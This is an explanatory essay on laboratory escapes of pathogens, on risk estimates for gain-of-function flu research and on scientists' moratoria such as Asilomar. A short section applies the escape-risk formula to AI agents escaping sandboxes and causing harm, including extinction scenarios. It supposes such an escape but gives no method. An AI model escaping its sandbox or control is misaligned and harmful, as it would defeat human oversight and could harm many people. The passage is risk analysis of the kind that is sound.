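In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease appeared on a cattle farm in Surrey, England, after six years without a case in the country. The strain dated from 1967 and no longer circulated anywhere, but a government-backed research institute and a vaccine plant owned by the company Merial both used it at the nearby Pirbright site. Investigators found damage to a pipe that carried the plant's waste water to the institute's treatment works. Partly treated waste had leaked into the ground, and floodwater and the tyres of construction vehicles carried contaminated mud to the farms.

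Each organisation blamed the other. The plant handled the virus in batches of thousands of litres and the institute in tiny amounts, which suggests the virus came from the plant, but both used the same pipe. Officials lifted restrictions too early and missed an infected farm just outside their ten-kilometre search area, so a second cluster appeared in September. The disease reached eight premises, and officials had 1,578 animals killed. Estimated losses were £200 million.

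**Lanzhou, 2019.** A plant in the Chinese city of Lanzhou made a vaccine against brucellosis, a bacterial disease that people usually catch from livestock. In July and August 2019 it used expired disinfectant, which failed to kill the bacteria in the waste gas from its fermentation tanks. The wind carried the bacteria to a veterinary research institute and the surrounding neighbourhoods. The first infections were discovered at the institute in November, after the leak had ended.

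By the end of November 2020, the city's health commission had tested 68,571 people and found 10,528 infections. It reported no deaths, probably in part because the bacterium was a weakened vaccine strain, but brucellosis can be a long and painful illness. The outbreak is the largest laboratory-related one of its kind on record.

### Factories as well as laboratories

The Sverdlovsk and Lanzhou escapes came from production plants, and the Pirbright virus probably did too. The 1977 flu may also have come from vaccine work. Such plants grow pathogens in quantities that research laboratories never need, so the same small defect can release far more. In the 2000 to 2021 list, vaccine plants account for four of the 16 escapes but more than 99 per cent of the known human infections, nearly all of them in Lanzhou.

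Nobody has traced any of the five escapes to an experiment meant to make a pathogen spread more easily, so a ban on dangerous gain-of-function research would have prevented none of them. Campaigners who cite Lanzhou in favour of such a ban are citing a different kind of accident. But the SARS cases show that a virus can also infect staff at research laboratories, including one at BSL-4, and sometimes people outside.

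### Irkutsk: a death without a diagnosis

On September 29, 2026, a hospital in Siberia admitted a worker from the Irkutsk Anti-Plague Research Institute with severe pneumonia. She died on October 2. Russian media named her as Darya Shipilova, aged 28. Authorities quarantined about 200 of her contacts. Rumors circulated that she had dropped a test tube of live bacteria, or had fallen ill after visiting Thailand or the Mongolian border, but no public evidence supported any of them, according to The Korea Times' *What do we know about plague institute lab worker's death in Russia?* (2026).

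Russia's health regulator denied that a laboratory accident had occurred. By October 7 it had run nearly 5,000 laboratory tests without finding a dangerous pathogen, and two inspection commissions had found no accident at the institute, according to Xinhua's *No epidemic risks from pneumonia case in Russia's Irkutsk* (2026). The World Health Organization (WHO) had learned of the death from the media. Russia answered WHO's questions on October 6, but WHO still lacked enough information for a full risk assessment, according to Qazinform's *Pneumonia of undetermined cause*. WHO also asked about media reports that a second employee had pneumonia.

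Russia later told WHO that no further cases of severe pneumonia were linked to the death, and that Shipilova and all her contacts had tested negative for the high-threat pathogens included in the tests. WHO's *Pneumonia of undetermined etiology* (2026) found no evidence of continuing transmission but called the missing diagnosis a key uncertainty. Young's *Russia's plague lab mystery* (2026) noted on October 27 that Russian officials had still not disclosed what caused the pneumonia or why they had responded on such a scale.

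The Ukrainian news agency UNN, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that WHO asked Russia for more details five times and that inspectors had warned the institute about safety problems for years. UNN's *The Russian Federation refused to disclose data to the WHO* also states that Shipilova was infected at the institute, which nobody has established. A poor safety record makes a laboratory infection more plausible but is not evidence that one happened.

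Her contacts stayed healthy, which is good evidence that she did not start an outbreak. It is much weaker evidence about what killed her, because many infections do not pass easily between people. Even a diagnosis of plague would not show that she caught it at the institute, since wild rodents and their fleas carry the bacterium in Siberia. Investigators would need to compare the strain with those the institute keeps. Without a diagnosis or a sample that outsiders can test, the case can't be confirmed or ruled out as a laboratory-acquired infection.

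### Barcelona: suspicion without a match

Two wild boar found dead near Barcelona in November 2025 had African swine fever, which kills pigs but does not infect people. Spain had not had a case since 1994. The carcasses lay a few hundred metres from CReSA, an animal health laboratory that had spent October and November testing a vaccine on 15 pigs with a weakened, genetically modified form of the virus.

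There was also a possible escape route, because the laboratory's carcass digester, which uses heat and chemicals to sterilise the bodies of infected animals, failed after torrential rain on November 6. When El País asked what had happened, a spokeswoman said this was "private information". On December 5 Spain's agriculture ministry publicly raised the possibility of an escape, and then appointed an expert committee.

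El País' *El enigma del brote de peste porcina africana en Barcelona* (2026) describes the committee's preliminary report, which contains evidence against that explanation. Some of the infected boar seem to have died from infections that began before the digester failed, possibly as early as the summer. A European Union veterinary team that visited the laboratory therefore thought it highly unlikely that the digester was to blame. However, the dates do not rule out an earlier escape by another route, and the estimate that some infections might go back to the summer came from CReSA's own experts.

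The virus in the boar was genetically very similar to a reference strain from Georgia that many laboratories use, which first made people suspect a laboratory escape. But infoLibre's *El virus de la peste porcina africana no se ‘escapó’ del laboratorio* explains that it had lost about 10,000 letters of its genetic code, including at least 21 genes, and had several smaller changes. The ministry's central veterinary laboratory tested 81 samples, including 69 from experiments that CReSA had done in 2025, and none had the outbreak strain's distinctive markers. This is substantial evidence against an escape from the work those samples represent, but weaker evidence about any material missing from the inventory, which CReSA itself supplied.

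The committee found contaminated food a more coherent explanation, since meat products often carry the virus over long distances and the area has busy roads and railways. But it called its analysis "strictly provisional" and declined to say how likely each explanation was while other investigations continued, according to Diari de Sabadell's *La teoria de l'entrepà contaminat torna a guanyar força*. Headlines saying that the virus had not escaped from the laboratory overstated the committee's findings.

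On July 1, 2026, as part of the judicial investigation, police with a court order searched CReSA a second time and took samples and data, according to Libertad Digital's *Nuevo registro en el laboratorio de la Generalidad para aclarar el origen* (2026). Redacción Médica's *Nuevo registro en el laboratorio sospechoso de la fuga de peste porcina* (2026) reports that they also entered the Severo Ochoa molecular biology centre, which belongs to Spain's national research council. A search shows that investigators wanted more evidence, but it doesn't show that they had found a leak.

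A year into the outbreak, its origin was still the main open question, according to Interempresas' *Un año de dudas y pérdidas de 1.000 millones de euros*. Almost 460 animals had tested positive, all within one area and none on a farm, but the outbreak had led to losses of about €1 billion. Whatever its origin, it shows how expensive an escaped animal disease could be even if no person falls ill.

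### What depends on the origin of COVID-19

Official bodies disagree about the origin of COVID-19. In 2021, a joint WHO-China mission called a laboratory origin "extremely unlikely". WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens later judged spread from animals to be the best-supported explanation, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because it had not received all the information it requested.

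American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of Covid-19. In assessments made public by 2023, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured a natural origin with low confidence. The Department of Energy favoured a laboratory accident with low confidence, and the FBI favoured one with moderate confidence. The CIA came to favour a laboratory origin in January 2025, also with low confidence. In intelligence reports, "low confidence" means that the information is thin, fragmentary or hard to trust.

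The main evidence about the origin of Covid-19 is ambiguous. Many early patients had links to a market in Wuhan, and investigators found traces of the virus around stalls that sold wildlife, but infected people could have left those traces. Nobody has identified an animal that passed the virus to humans. Wuhan also has two major centres of coronavirus research, which makes a laboratory accident possible but doesn't show that one occurred.

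Most of what the accident record shows holds whether or not COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan. Within a year, the earlier SARS virus infected workers at three institutes, in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. Procedures failed in Singapore and Taiwan, and in Beijing the virus spread to the public. Better accident reporting would be worth having even if COVID-19 came from an animal, because it would have made the dispute over the origin easier to settle.

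If COVID-19 began in a laboratory, a single accident has killed millions of people, and estimates of how bad an escape can be would no longer have to rely on models and the relatively mild flu of 1977. Estimates of how often laboratories fail would change much less, because COVID-19 would add only one case to a list of 70.

### Why containment fails

Human error appears in nearly every case, but calling it that can put too much blame on the person who made the last mistake. The scientist in Taiwan cleaned up a spill carelessly, but WHO investigators found that the laboratory had shifts of 12 to 14 hours and no system for reporting incidents. The student in Singapore could not have known that his West Nile samples contained SARS. Blacksell and colleagues trace many mistakes to poor training or a poor grasp of what could go wrong, which are largely the responsibility of those who run the laboratory.

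Laboratories can eliminate some errors by changing their equipment. In an early study of 50 typhoid infections among laboratory workers, dating back to 1885, the route of infection could be established in 23 cases. In 16 of those, the worker had sucked liquid up a glass tube by mouth. Mechanical pipettes removed the need to do this. It's harder to prevent a hurried decision about a leaking bag, but a laboratory can at least avoid leaving one tired person to make it alone.

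Failures caused by poor maintenance tend to develop more slowly. At Pirbright, people had known about the damaged drains long before the virus escaped, and workers at the Sverdlovsk plant had complained about clogged filters and neglected checks. In Lanzhou, the disinfectant was past its marked expiry date. These failures should be easier to prevent than a slip of the hand, because an inspector can find them before anything escapes. They persist partly because repairs cost money immediately, while a damaged barrier may do no harm for years.

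Sometimes a process meant to kill a pathogen leaves some of it alive. This failure, called incomplete inactivation, is particularly dangerous because staff who believe the sample is dead may take it out of containment and post it, handle it on an open bench or inject it into people. In 2015 investigators discovered that Dugway Proving Ground, a US military site in Utah, had been sending out live anthrax bacteria that its staff thought they had killed, though no one fell ill.

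The consequences were much worse in 1955, when Cutter Laboratories in California sold polio vaccine containing live virus. The vaccine left 164 people severely paralysed and killed 10. The Swedish virologist Sven Gard had already presented evidence that the inactivation method was unreliable. Many outbreaks of Venezuelan equine encephalitis between the 1930s and the early 1970s also came from horse vaccine that still contained live virus. Large outbreaks stopped for almost 20 years after manufacturers switched to a weakened strain in 1973. A laboratory can reduce this risk by testing whether anything will still grow from a treated sample before releasing it, but the test takes time and can miss a few survivors.

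Late or false reporting gives an escaped pathogen more time to spread and makes the next accident more likely. Countries have stronger reasons to report animal diseases promptly than human ones. They must notify the World Organisation for Animal Health within 24 hours of confirming a case, and delay can bring trade bans, while WHO has no comparable penalty for reporting human disease late. Companies can hide accidents too. Another maker of polio vaccine, Wyeth, was linked to 37 cases of paralysis in the 1950s, and the report on them stayed confidential.

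The Beijing infections show how one unreported accident can lead to another. Two students at the institute were in hospital with SARS in February 2004, but the joint report by WHO and China that spring omitted their cases, which became public only later. If the institute had investigated these infections at once, it could have tested the solution meant to kill the virus and closed the contaminated microscopy room before a third student fell ill in March.

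## How large the risk from a laboratory escape is

Counts of past accidents don't show how dangerous a particular experiment is. Risk analysts therefore split the danger into parts and estimate each one. For a virus that could cause a pandemic, they use the formula

expected deaths per laboratory-year = infection rate × chance of uncontrolled spread × death toll.

The infection rate is the chance that a worker in the laboratory catches the virus in a given year. The chance of uncontrolled spread is the chance that this infection starts an outbreak that health authorities cannot stop. The death toll is the number of people the resulting pandemic would kill worldwide.

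The result is an average over many laboratory-years. In almost all of them nobody dies, but in a very rare one millions might. The formula leaves out theft, deliberate misuse, and escapes through drains or waste gas. It also excludes economic losses and nonfatal illnesses.

### Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a specialist in health security, applied the formula to flu viruses that scientists had made both deadly and transmissible. They called their calculation illustrative and invited others to challenge the numbers.

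Estimates of the infection rate came from two sources. American laboratories in the select agent programme reported four infections at BSL-3 between 2004 and 2010. An average of 292 laboratories took part over those seven years, which makes 2,044 laboratory-years and a rate of about 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year. The true BSL-3 rate must be higher, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include BSL-2 and BSL-4 laboratories, for which the government published no separate figures. The other source was the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), whose BSL-3 laboratories had three infections in 634,500 hours of work. That is about 1 per cent per full-time worker per year, or about 5 per cent per year for a laboratory with five such workers.

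Researchers have to use models to estimate the chance of uncontrolled spread. Even a transmissible virus may die out early, because the first patient may infect nobody or doctors may isolate the patient in time. In *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (2013), Merler and colleagues simulated an escape in a population like that of the Netherlands. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent based on this study, and at 5 to 60 per cent based on simpler models.

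To estimate the death toll, they assumed that the virus would infect 24 to 38 per cent of the world's 7 billion people, the same share of the population as in past flu pandemics. They assumed that it would kill 1 to 60 per cent of those infected. The low figure is for a greatly weakened virus, and the high figure is about the share of known human H5N1 patients who died.

With the 0.2 per cent infection rate, these figures give a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. The original paper miscalculated the death toll, and Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) corrected it to between 20 million and 1.6 billion. This gives 2,000 to 1.6 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. The uncorrected figures, which start at 2 million deaths, still appear in later work such as the ethical analysis *Gain-of-Function Research*.

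### A worked example

Suppose the infection rate is 0.2 per cent and the chance of uncontrolled spread is 10 per cent. The chance of a pandemic is then 0.02 per cent per laboratory-year, or one in 5,000. Over 1,000 laboratory-years, the chance of at least one pandemic is

1 − (1 − 0.0002)^1000 ≈ 18 per cent.

According to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, 14 laboratories in 2017 were working on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. Fourteen laboratories would accumulate 1,000 laboratory-years in about 71 years.

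If the infection rate is ten times lower, the chance of a pandemic over the same period falls from 18 to 2 per cent, and if it is ten times higher, the chance rises to 86 per cent. Reducing the chance of spread from 10 to 1 per cent has the same effect as reducing the infection rate tenfold, because the chance of a pandemic depends only on the product of the two. The death toll does not affect that chance, but expected deaths rise in proportion to it, from 4,000 per laboratory-year with a toll of 20 million to 40,000 with a toll of 200 million.

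### Fouchier's reply

The virologist Ron Fouchier led one of the two groups that made H5N1 viruses spread between ferrets. His paper *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) used the same formula but argued that averages from ordinary laboratories do not apply to his own, at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam. His staff handle the virus through gloves fitted to airtight boxes, kept at low pressure so that any leak draws air inwards. They work in pairs when handling animals and are vaccinated against H5N1. After a possible exposure, they take antiviral drugs and go into quarantine.

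Fouchier calculated that an infection in his laboratory would spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years. The table shows how he arrived at this figure and the main objections that Lipsitch and Inglesby raised in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015).

| Fouchier's adjustment | Reduces the risk by a factor of | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
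|---|---|---|
| Counting only infections with viruses, of which there were none, and only his ten workers | About 14 | Nothing shows that virus laboratories are safer than bacteria laboratories |
| Airtight boxes, protective equipment, training and work in pairs | 10 | The figure is arbitrary |
| Vaccination | About 3 | The original rate already includes many vaccinated workers |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | The original rate already includes prompt treatment, too |
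| Less virus released by vaccinated, treated patients | 100 | A factor of 5 to 8 is more likely, if the infection is noticed in time |
| Quarantine | 100 | Many infections are not noticed before they can spread |
| A virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | The experiments were meant to show what could happen in people |

Together these adjustments reduce the risk by a factor of about 40 million. They lower the infection rate by a factor of 2,000 and the chance of spread by a factor of 20,000, mostly because of the two adjustments of 100.

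The first adjustment is weaker than it looks. If an accident has not happened in *n* years, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its annual rate is below about 3/*n*, not 1/*n*, because a rate of 3/*n* would still produce no accidents in *n* years about one time in 20. For 2,044 laboratory-years that limit is 0.15 per cent, which is close to the 0.2 per cent Fouchier wanted to replace. There were fewer laboratory-years of work on viruses at BSL-3, so the proper limit is higher.

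The factor of 100 for quarantine is also too large. Merler and colleagues found a 5 to 15 per cent chance that nobody would detect an escape, so even if quarantine worked in every detected case, it could reduce the chance of spread by a factor of only about 7 to 20.

None of these measures protects people who receive a pathogen by mistake, as happened in three incidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014, one involving H5N1.

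Fouchier is right that an average for all BSL-3 laboratories probably overstates the risk in his. Lipsitch and Inglesby agree that his extra precautions should lower the estimate somewhat. The select agent laboratories reported 11 infections between 2004 and 2010, and none spread to another person. Fouchier also objects to the 60 per cent death rate, because people with mild H5N1 may never see a doctor. Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that there is little evidence of many missed cases, though they consider the matter unsettled.

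A very careful laboratory is perhaps ten or even a hundred times safer than average. But Fouchier's figure of once in 33 billion years is not credible, because the calculation itself could be wrong, as the calculation for the Castle Bravo bomb test was. Even a 1 per cent chance that the true risk is 0.01 per cent a year, the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, adds a risk of one in a million a year, which is about 30,000 times Fouchier's figure.

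### Klotz's estimates

Fouchier assessed one laboratory, but a policy has to cover all of them. In *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (2014), Lynn Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and Sylvester estimated the risk from the whole field. They assumed that ten laboratories would each work for ten years with an infection rate of 0.2 per cent, and found an 18 per cent chance of at least one escape. This is the chance that an infected worker leaves the laboratory, not the chance of a pandemic, though it happens to match the figure in the worked example.

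In their worst case, the chance of a pandemic within those ten years is 27 per cent. This assumes a 30 per cent chance of uncontrolled spread and a 2.4 per cent yearly chance of escape, which they derived from an early government assessment of a planned animal disease laboratory in Kansas. The government later lowered its estimate for that laboratory drastically, but a National Research Council committee judged the new figures far too optimistic. Still, an estimate for foot-and-mouth disease at a large animal facility is a poor guide to the risk at flu laboratories.

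Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, then tried Fouchier's infection rate of one in a million per laboratory-year. Assuming a 10 per cent chance of uncontrolled spread and 140 million deaths in a pandemic, Klotz still calculated 14 expected deaths per laboratory-year. But Klotz did not use Fouchier's estimate of the chance of spread, which was 0.003 per cent at most and would reduce the expected deaths to about 0.004. The result therefore depends on whether vaccination, drugs and quarantine would stop an infected worker from starting an outbreak.

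Klotz (2019) argues that no ethics board would approve a study of human subjects that might kill a hundred people or more. The comparison with laboratory escapes is imperfect, because an expected toll of 100 deaths may reflect a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. Still, it is hard to see why the public, which never agreed to the risk, should have less protection than volunteers.

Klotz (2019), in *Supplementary material for “Human error in high-biocontainment labs”*, counted 749 incidents reported by American select agent laboratories from 2009 to 2015 and attributed 79 per cent of them to human error. There were also six infections that workers had not noticed or reported, among about 200 BSL-3 laboratories a year. This is a rate of roughly 0.4 per cent per laboratory-year, twice the earlier rate.

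Klotz counts such infections in laboratory workers as releases into the community because the workers go home. But most recorded infections were with pathogens that spread poorly between people, and an infected worker who goes home does not always start an outbreak. In 1990 a Soviet scientist with Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola virus, entertained ten guests at home before he went to hospital, and none of them caught it.

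### The Gryphon assessment

The US government commissioned its own assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which reported in 2016. Klotz writes that data on human error in high-containment laboratories were so scarce that Gryphon used data from the transport, chemical and nuclear industries.

According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon's work suggests a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent yearly chance that an accident in this research anywhere in the United States would cause a pandemic. Dividing that chance among the 15 laboratories Klotz counted under the American funding pause of 2014 gives about 0.0001 to 0.007 per cent per laboratory-year. This is roughly 15 to 75 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's range but at least 40,000 times higher than Fouchier's. The comparison is rough, because Gryphon's assessment and the pause may not have covered the same work.

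*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles Gryphon's figures to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies them by four, assuming that three-quarters of the research takes place elsewhere. This gives a worldwide chance of 0.016 to 0.8 per cent a year.

| Estimate | Infection rate per laboratory-year | Chance of uncontrolled spread | Death toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 0.2% | 5–60% | 20 million to 1.6 billion |
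| Fouchier, for his own laboratory | 0.0001% | 0.00025–0.003% | No figure, but he calls the range above unrealistic |
| Klotz, using Fouchier's infection rate | 0.0001% | 10% | 140 million |
| Gryphon, for the whole United States | The two combined: 0.002–0.1% a year | | 4 to 80 million, for natural flu strains |

Every estimate except Fouchier's puts the risk high enough that the research would need a substantial benefit to justify it. The estimates don't establish the size of the risk much more precisely than that, because they rely on overlapping data about a few infections and on models of an event that nobody has observed directly.

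### Why a clean record is weak evidence

Fouchier points out that laboratories had studied flu transmission for a decade without a recorded infection, and that there had been no recorded release of a flu virus in more than a century. He does not count the 1977 flu, because its origin is unknown and containment was limited at the time.

Almost every estimate of the risk predicts that there would have been no pandemic so far. If 14 laboratories had each worked on transmissible bird flu for 15 years (210 laboratory-years), a risk of 0.02 per cent per laboratory-year would give a 96 per cent chance of no pandemic. A risk of 0.1 per cent would still give an 81 per cent chance. The absence of a pandemic is evidence against risks above about 1.4 per cent per laboratory-year, but neither side proposes a central estimate that high.

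Small failures provide evidence about risk much sooner than the absence of pandemics does, because there are enough of them to count. A laboratory that regularly tests its staff for silent infections could learn something about its infection rate within a few years. Lipsitch and Inglesby note that many high-containment laboratories do not routinely test for them.

### What the research has contributed

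Fouchier compares the laboratory risk with natural flu pandemics, which have occurred about once every 30 years, or 3.3 per cent a year. In the worked example, 14 laboratories would add 0.28 per cent a year, about one-twelfth of the natural rate. If a laboratory pandemic were as deadly as a natural one, the research would have to prevent one natural pandemic in twelve, or save as many lives in some other way, to offset the added risk.

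The main benefit claimed for the ferret experiments is better surveillance. Warmbrod and colleagues explain that the experiments were meant to identify genetic changes that health authorities could look for in wild strains. The CDC has used the results. Its scientists said they had sent teams to Cambodia after finding such mutations in H5N1 there, and that similar markers had helped them judge the threat from another bird flu, H7N9. In principle, health authorities could also use the markers to decide which strains need a vaccine before a pandemic begins.

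Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that there is no evidence these decisions were better as a result, since nobody knows whether the strains with the markers were more dangerous. The effect of a mutation often depends on the rest of the virus's genes. One well-known marker, the mutation E627K, appeared repeatedly in the ferret experiments. But the 2009 pandemic virus lacked it, so a search for E627K would have missed the only pandemic flu of recent decades. When Fouchier's own laboratory added E627K to the 2009 virus, the mutation made no detectable difference to how the virus spread or how severe the disease was.

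Scientists also knew about the E627K mutation before the gain-of-function experiments, which supports the claim that safer methods can find such markers. But the dangerous experiments were needed to prove that a few mutations could make H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets. Lipsitch and Inglesby accept this but found no sign that the result had changed pandemic preparations. Some countries were already stockpiling H5N1 vaccine.

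The benefits also have to be compared with what the same money and scientists could achieve elsewhere. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) appeal to the Nuremberg Code, a founding statement of research ethics, under which an experiment that endangers human life must offer benefits that safer methods cannot. The safer research that would replace these experiments could also produce the unexpected discoveries that defenders often cite.

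Fouchier argues that ferret viruses may be harmless to people, but that would also make warnings based on the experiments less reliable. Lipsitch and Inglesby suppose that only a quarter of the viruses made in ferrets would be dangerous in humans. The risk would fall to a quarter, but three out of four warnings would be false. They conclude that the research might then be useless for surveillance, or worse. This doesn't follow, because a warning that is right one time in four could be very valuable if only one wild strain in a thousand is dangerous. Nobody knows whether the markers are anywhere near that accurate, and defenders of the experiments have not shown that they are.

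### Why the formula has no agreed inputs for AI

The formula can be adapted to AI by multiplying the chance that an agent escapes its sandbox by the chance that nobody can stop it and by the harm it would then do. None of these has an agreed value, and developers have no standard unit like the laboratory-year. A flu virus in a freezer keeps the same properties for decades, but each new AI model may be better than the last at finding gaps in its sandbox, so an escape rate measured on one model may not apply to the next.

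The harm is the hardest to estimate. Past flu pandemics at least suggest how many people a new virus might infect. For AI, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to kill everyone, while other people expect damage that engineers can repair. A 1 per cent chance that an uncontrolled escape kills all 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths per escape, but someone who thinks extinction is impossible might expect almost none. Accident rates at today's AI companies cannot show which estimate is right.

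## Whether moratoria called by biologists held

Biologists have several times agreed to halt experiments before anyone could quantify the risk. They paused genetic engineering experiments in 1974 and work on transmissible bird flu in 2012. They have also called for restraint in editing human embryos since 2015 and in building mirror organisms since 2024.

### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Some strains of this bacterium live in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught her on a summer course, telephoned Berg to object that the altered bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people. Berg asked other scientists, could not rule out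 the danger, and put the experiment off.

That halt applied to one laboratory, which lost its lead as a result. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that another of Berg's students, John Morrow, joined Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer in 1973 to copy frog DNA inside bacteria. Morrow chose frog DNA partly because it seemed much less likely to alarm anyone than a tumour virus. Berg learned of the experiment only after it had succeeded. Cohen and Boyer became the legal inventors of the technique, and neither Mertz nor Morrow shared in the patent.

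The wider halt began with a letter of July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). Its eleven signatories, who included Cohen and Boyer, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that such bacteria did not already carry
- joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria

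They wanted the halt to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading, and they asked for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

Nobody could force laboratories to comply with the moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, and several groups were already planning to use the new technique, which was fairly simple. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) nevertheless reports that scientists universally observed the moratorium, although many disliked it. Berg and Singer helped to organise it but could not check every laboratory, let alone secret military ones, so it's safer to say that nobody has documented a breach.

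Scientists also had practical reasons to comply. They had to wait only until a meeting a few months away, and an experiment they couldn't publish would bring them little credit. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for most of the research and could withdraw funding, as the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* points out.

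About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975. The meeting restarted most of the research, seven months after the letter, though people often remember it as the meeting that stopped the research. The organisers' report, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), recommended that containment match the estimated risk. It described four levels of precaution, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories with airlocks and showers.

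The report relied even more on biological barriers, meaning bacteria and carrier DNA too weak to survive outside the laboratory. It kept a few experiments on hold, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

NIH turned these ideas into detailed rules in July 1976. The rules assigned each experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, scientists had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, they also had to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

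NIH began to relax the rules in late 1978, as scientists learned more about the altered organisms. In 1995, Berg and Singer wrote that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and that some had become school exercises. They reported millions of experiments and no documented hazard to public health. The NIH rules still exist. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that NIH has tightened them in some areas and extended them to synthetic DNA.

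### Restraint or a short delay?

Imperiale and Casadevall call this history "a remarkable success story", and it was one as an attempt to do the work more safely. Scientists adopted weaker bacteria and a common set of precautions before the research spread to thousands of laboratories. They also loosened the precautions when the evidence allowed it, which regulators often fail to do.

The moratorium prevented very little research. It delayed the main experiments by seven months, and the number of laboratories still grew enormously. Its organisers had never meant to give up the technique, so it would be unfair to call this a failure, but the case is not evidence that scientists will abandon a valuable line of work.

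The case shows that scientists could act together on an uncertain danger and change their minds later. It does not show that the precautions prevented a disaster, because if the organisms were nearly harmless, as most biologists now believe, there would have been no disaster anyway.

Compliance worsened as the prospect of profit grew. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), racing to copy the insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. His colleagues discovered the breach on February 4 but kept working with the results for weeks before destroying them. The public learned of it through rumours. According to Yi, an observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

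The rules also changed where and how people worked. The Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert, another competitor in the insulin race, used a P4 laboratory in Britain, so the rules displaced his work, though to a place with strict containment. Boyer's company, Genentech, which won the race in 1978, avoided the P4 requirement by building an insulin gene from chemicals instead of copying a natural one. This method was also safer, since the rules were meant to guard against unknown fragments of natural DNA.

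### What Asilomar left out

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of humans and the military use of gene splicing. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but he wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research, and they left him out. Almost everyone there was a scientist, apart from some lawyers, officials and journalists.

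Berg and Singer defend the narrow agenda on the grounds that time was short, applications to humans were still speculative, and the effects on public health were more urgent. Worry about public debate had also helped bring about the moratorium. According to *Trust in Science*, a paper on genome editing that quotes Berg, researchers acted because they "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

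Asilomar's failure to discuss military uses looks worse in hindsight. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, points out that the Soviet Union had recently begun its secret biological weapons programme and that members of its friendly delegation at Asilomar were involved. A discussion probably would not have changed Soviet policy, since the government was willing to break a treaty. But the omission limits what the meeting can be said to have achieved, because weakened bacteria and airlocks protect against careless scientists but not against a government that wants to make a weapon.

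The organisers also kept quiet about Stanford's application for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique, filed in November 1974 during the moratorium. Berg found out a few weeks before Asilomar and was horrified. Cobb thinks that if the patent had become widely known, outsiders would have seen the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves as a way of getting rich.

Excluding the public did not prevent a public dispute. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH during the dispute, describes years of angry hearings, town meetings, draft laws and attempts to stop the research in court. Congress passed none of the proposed laws, so the scientists kept the self-regulation they wanted. A broader meeting might have spared them some of the conflict, but it might also have produced stricter rules or no agreement at all.

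### The bird flu pause

Fouchier's group did one of the two H5N1 experiments on ferrets, and a group led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, did the other. In Fouchier's experiment, healthy ferrets caught the altered virus from a sick one housed nearby. This contradicted a common belief that bird flu could not easily adapt to mammals.

Disputes followed over whether to publish the results and whether to continue the work. In December 2011 a US government advisory board on biosecurity recommended that journals leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments, mainly because it feared deliberate misuse. On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would pause such work for 60 days.

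The researchers paused experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals, and experiments with the live viruses that already did. According to Popular Science's *A New Moratorium on Research Into Engineered Avian Flu*, their announcement dealt with laboratory safety and did not address misuse, so they were not offering to discuss the danger that had worried the board.

The restriction on publication lasted only a few months. In March 2012 the board looked at revised manuscripts and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared by the end of June, while the laboratory work was still on hold.

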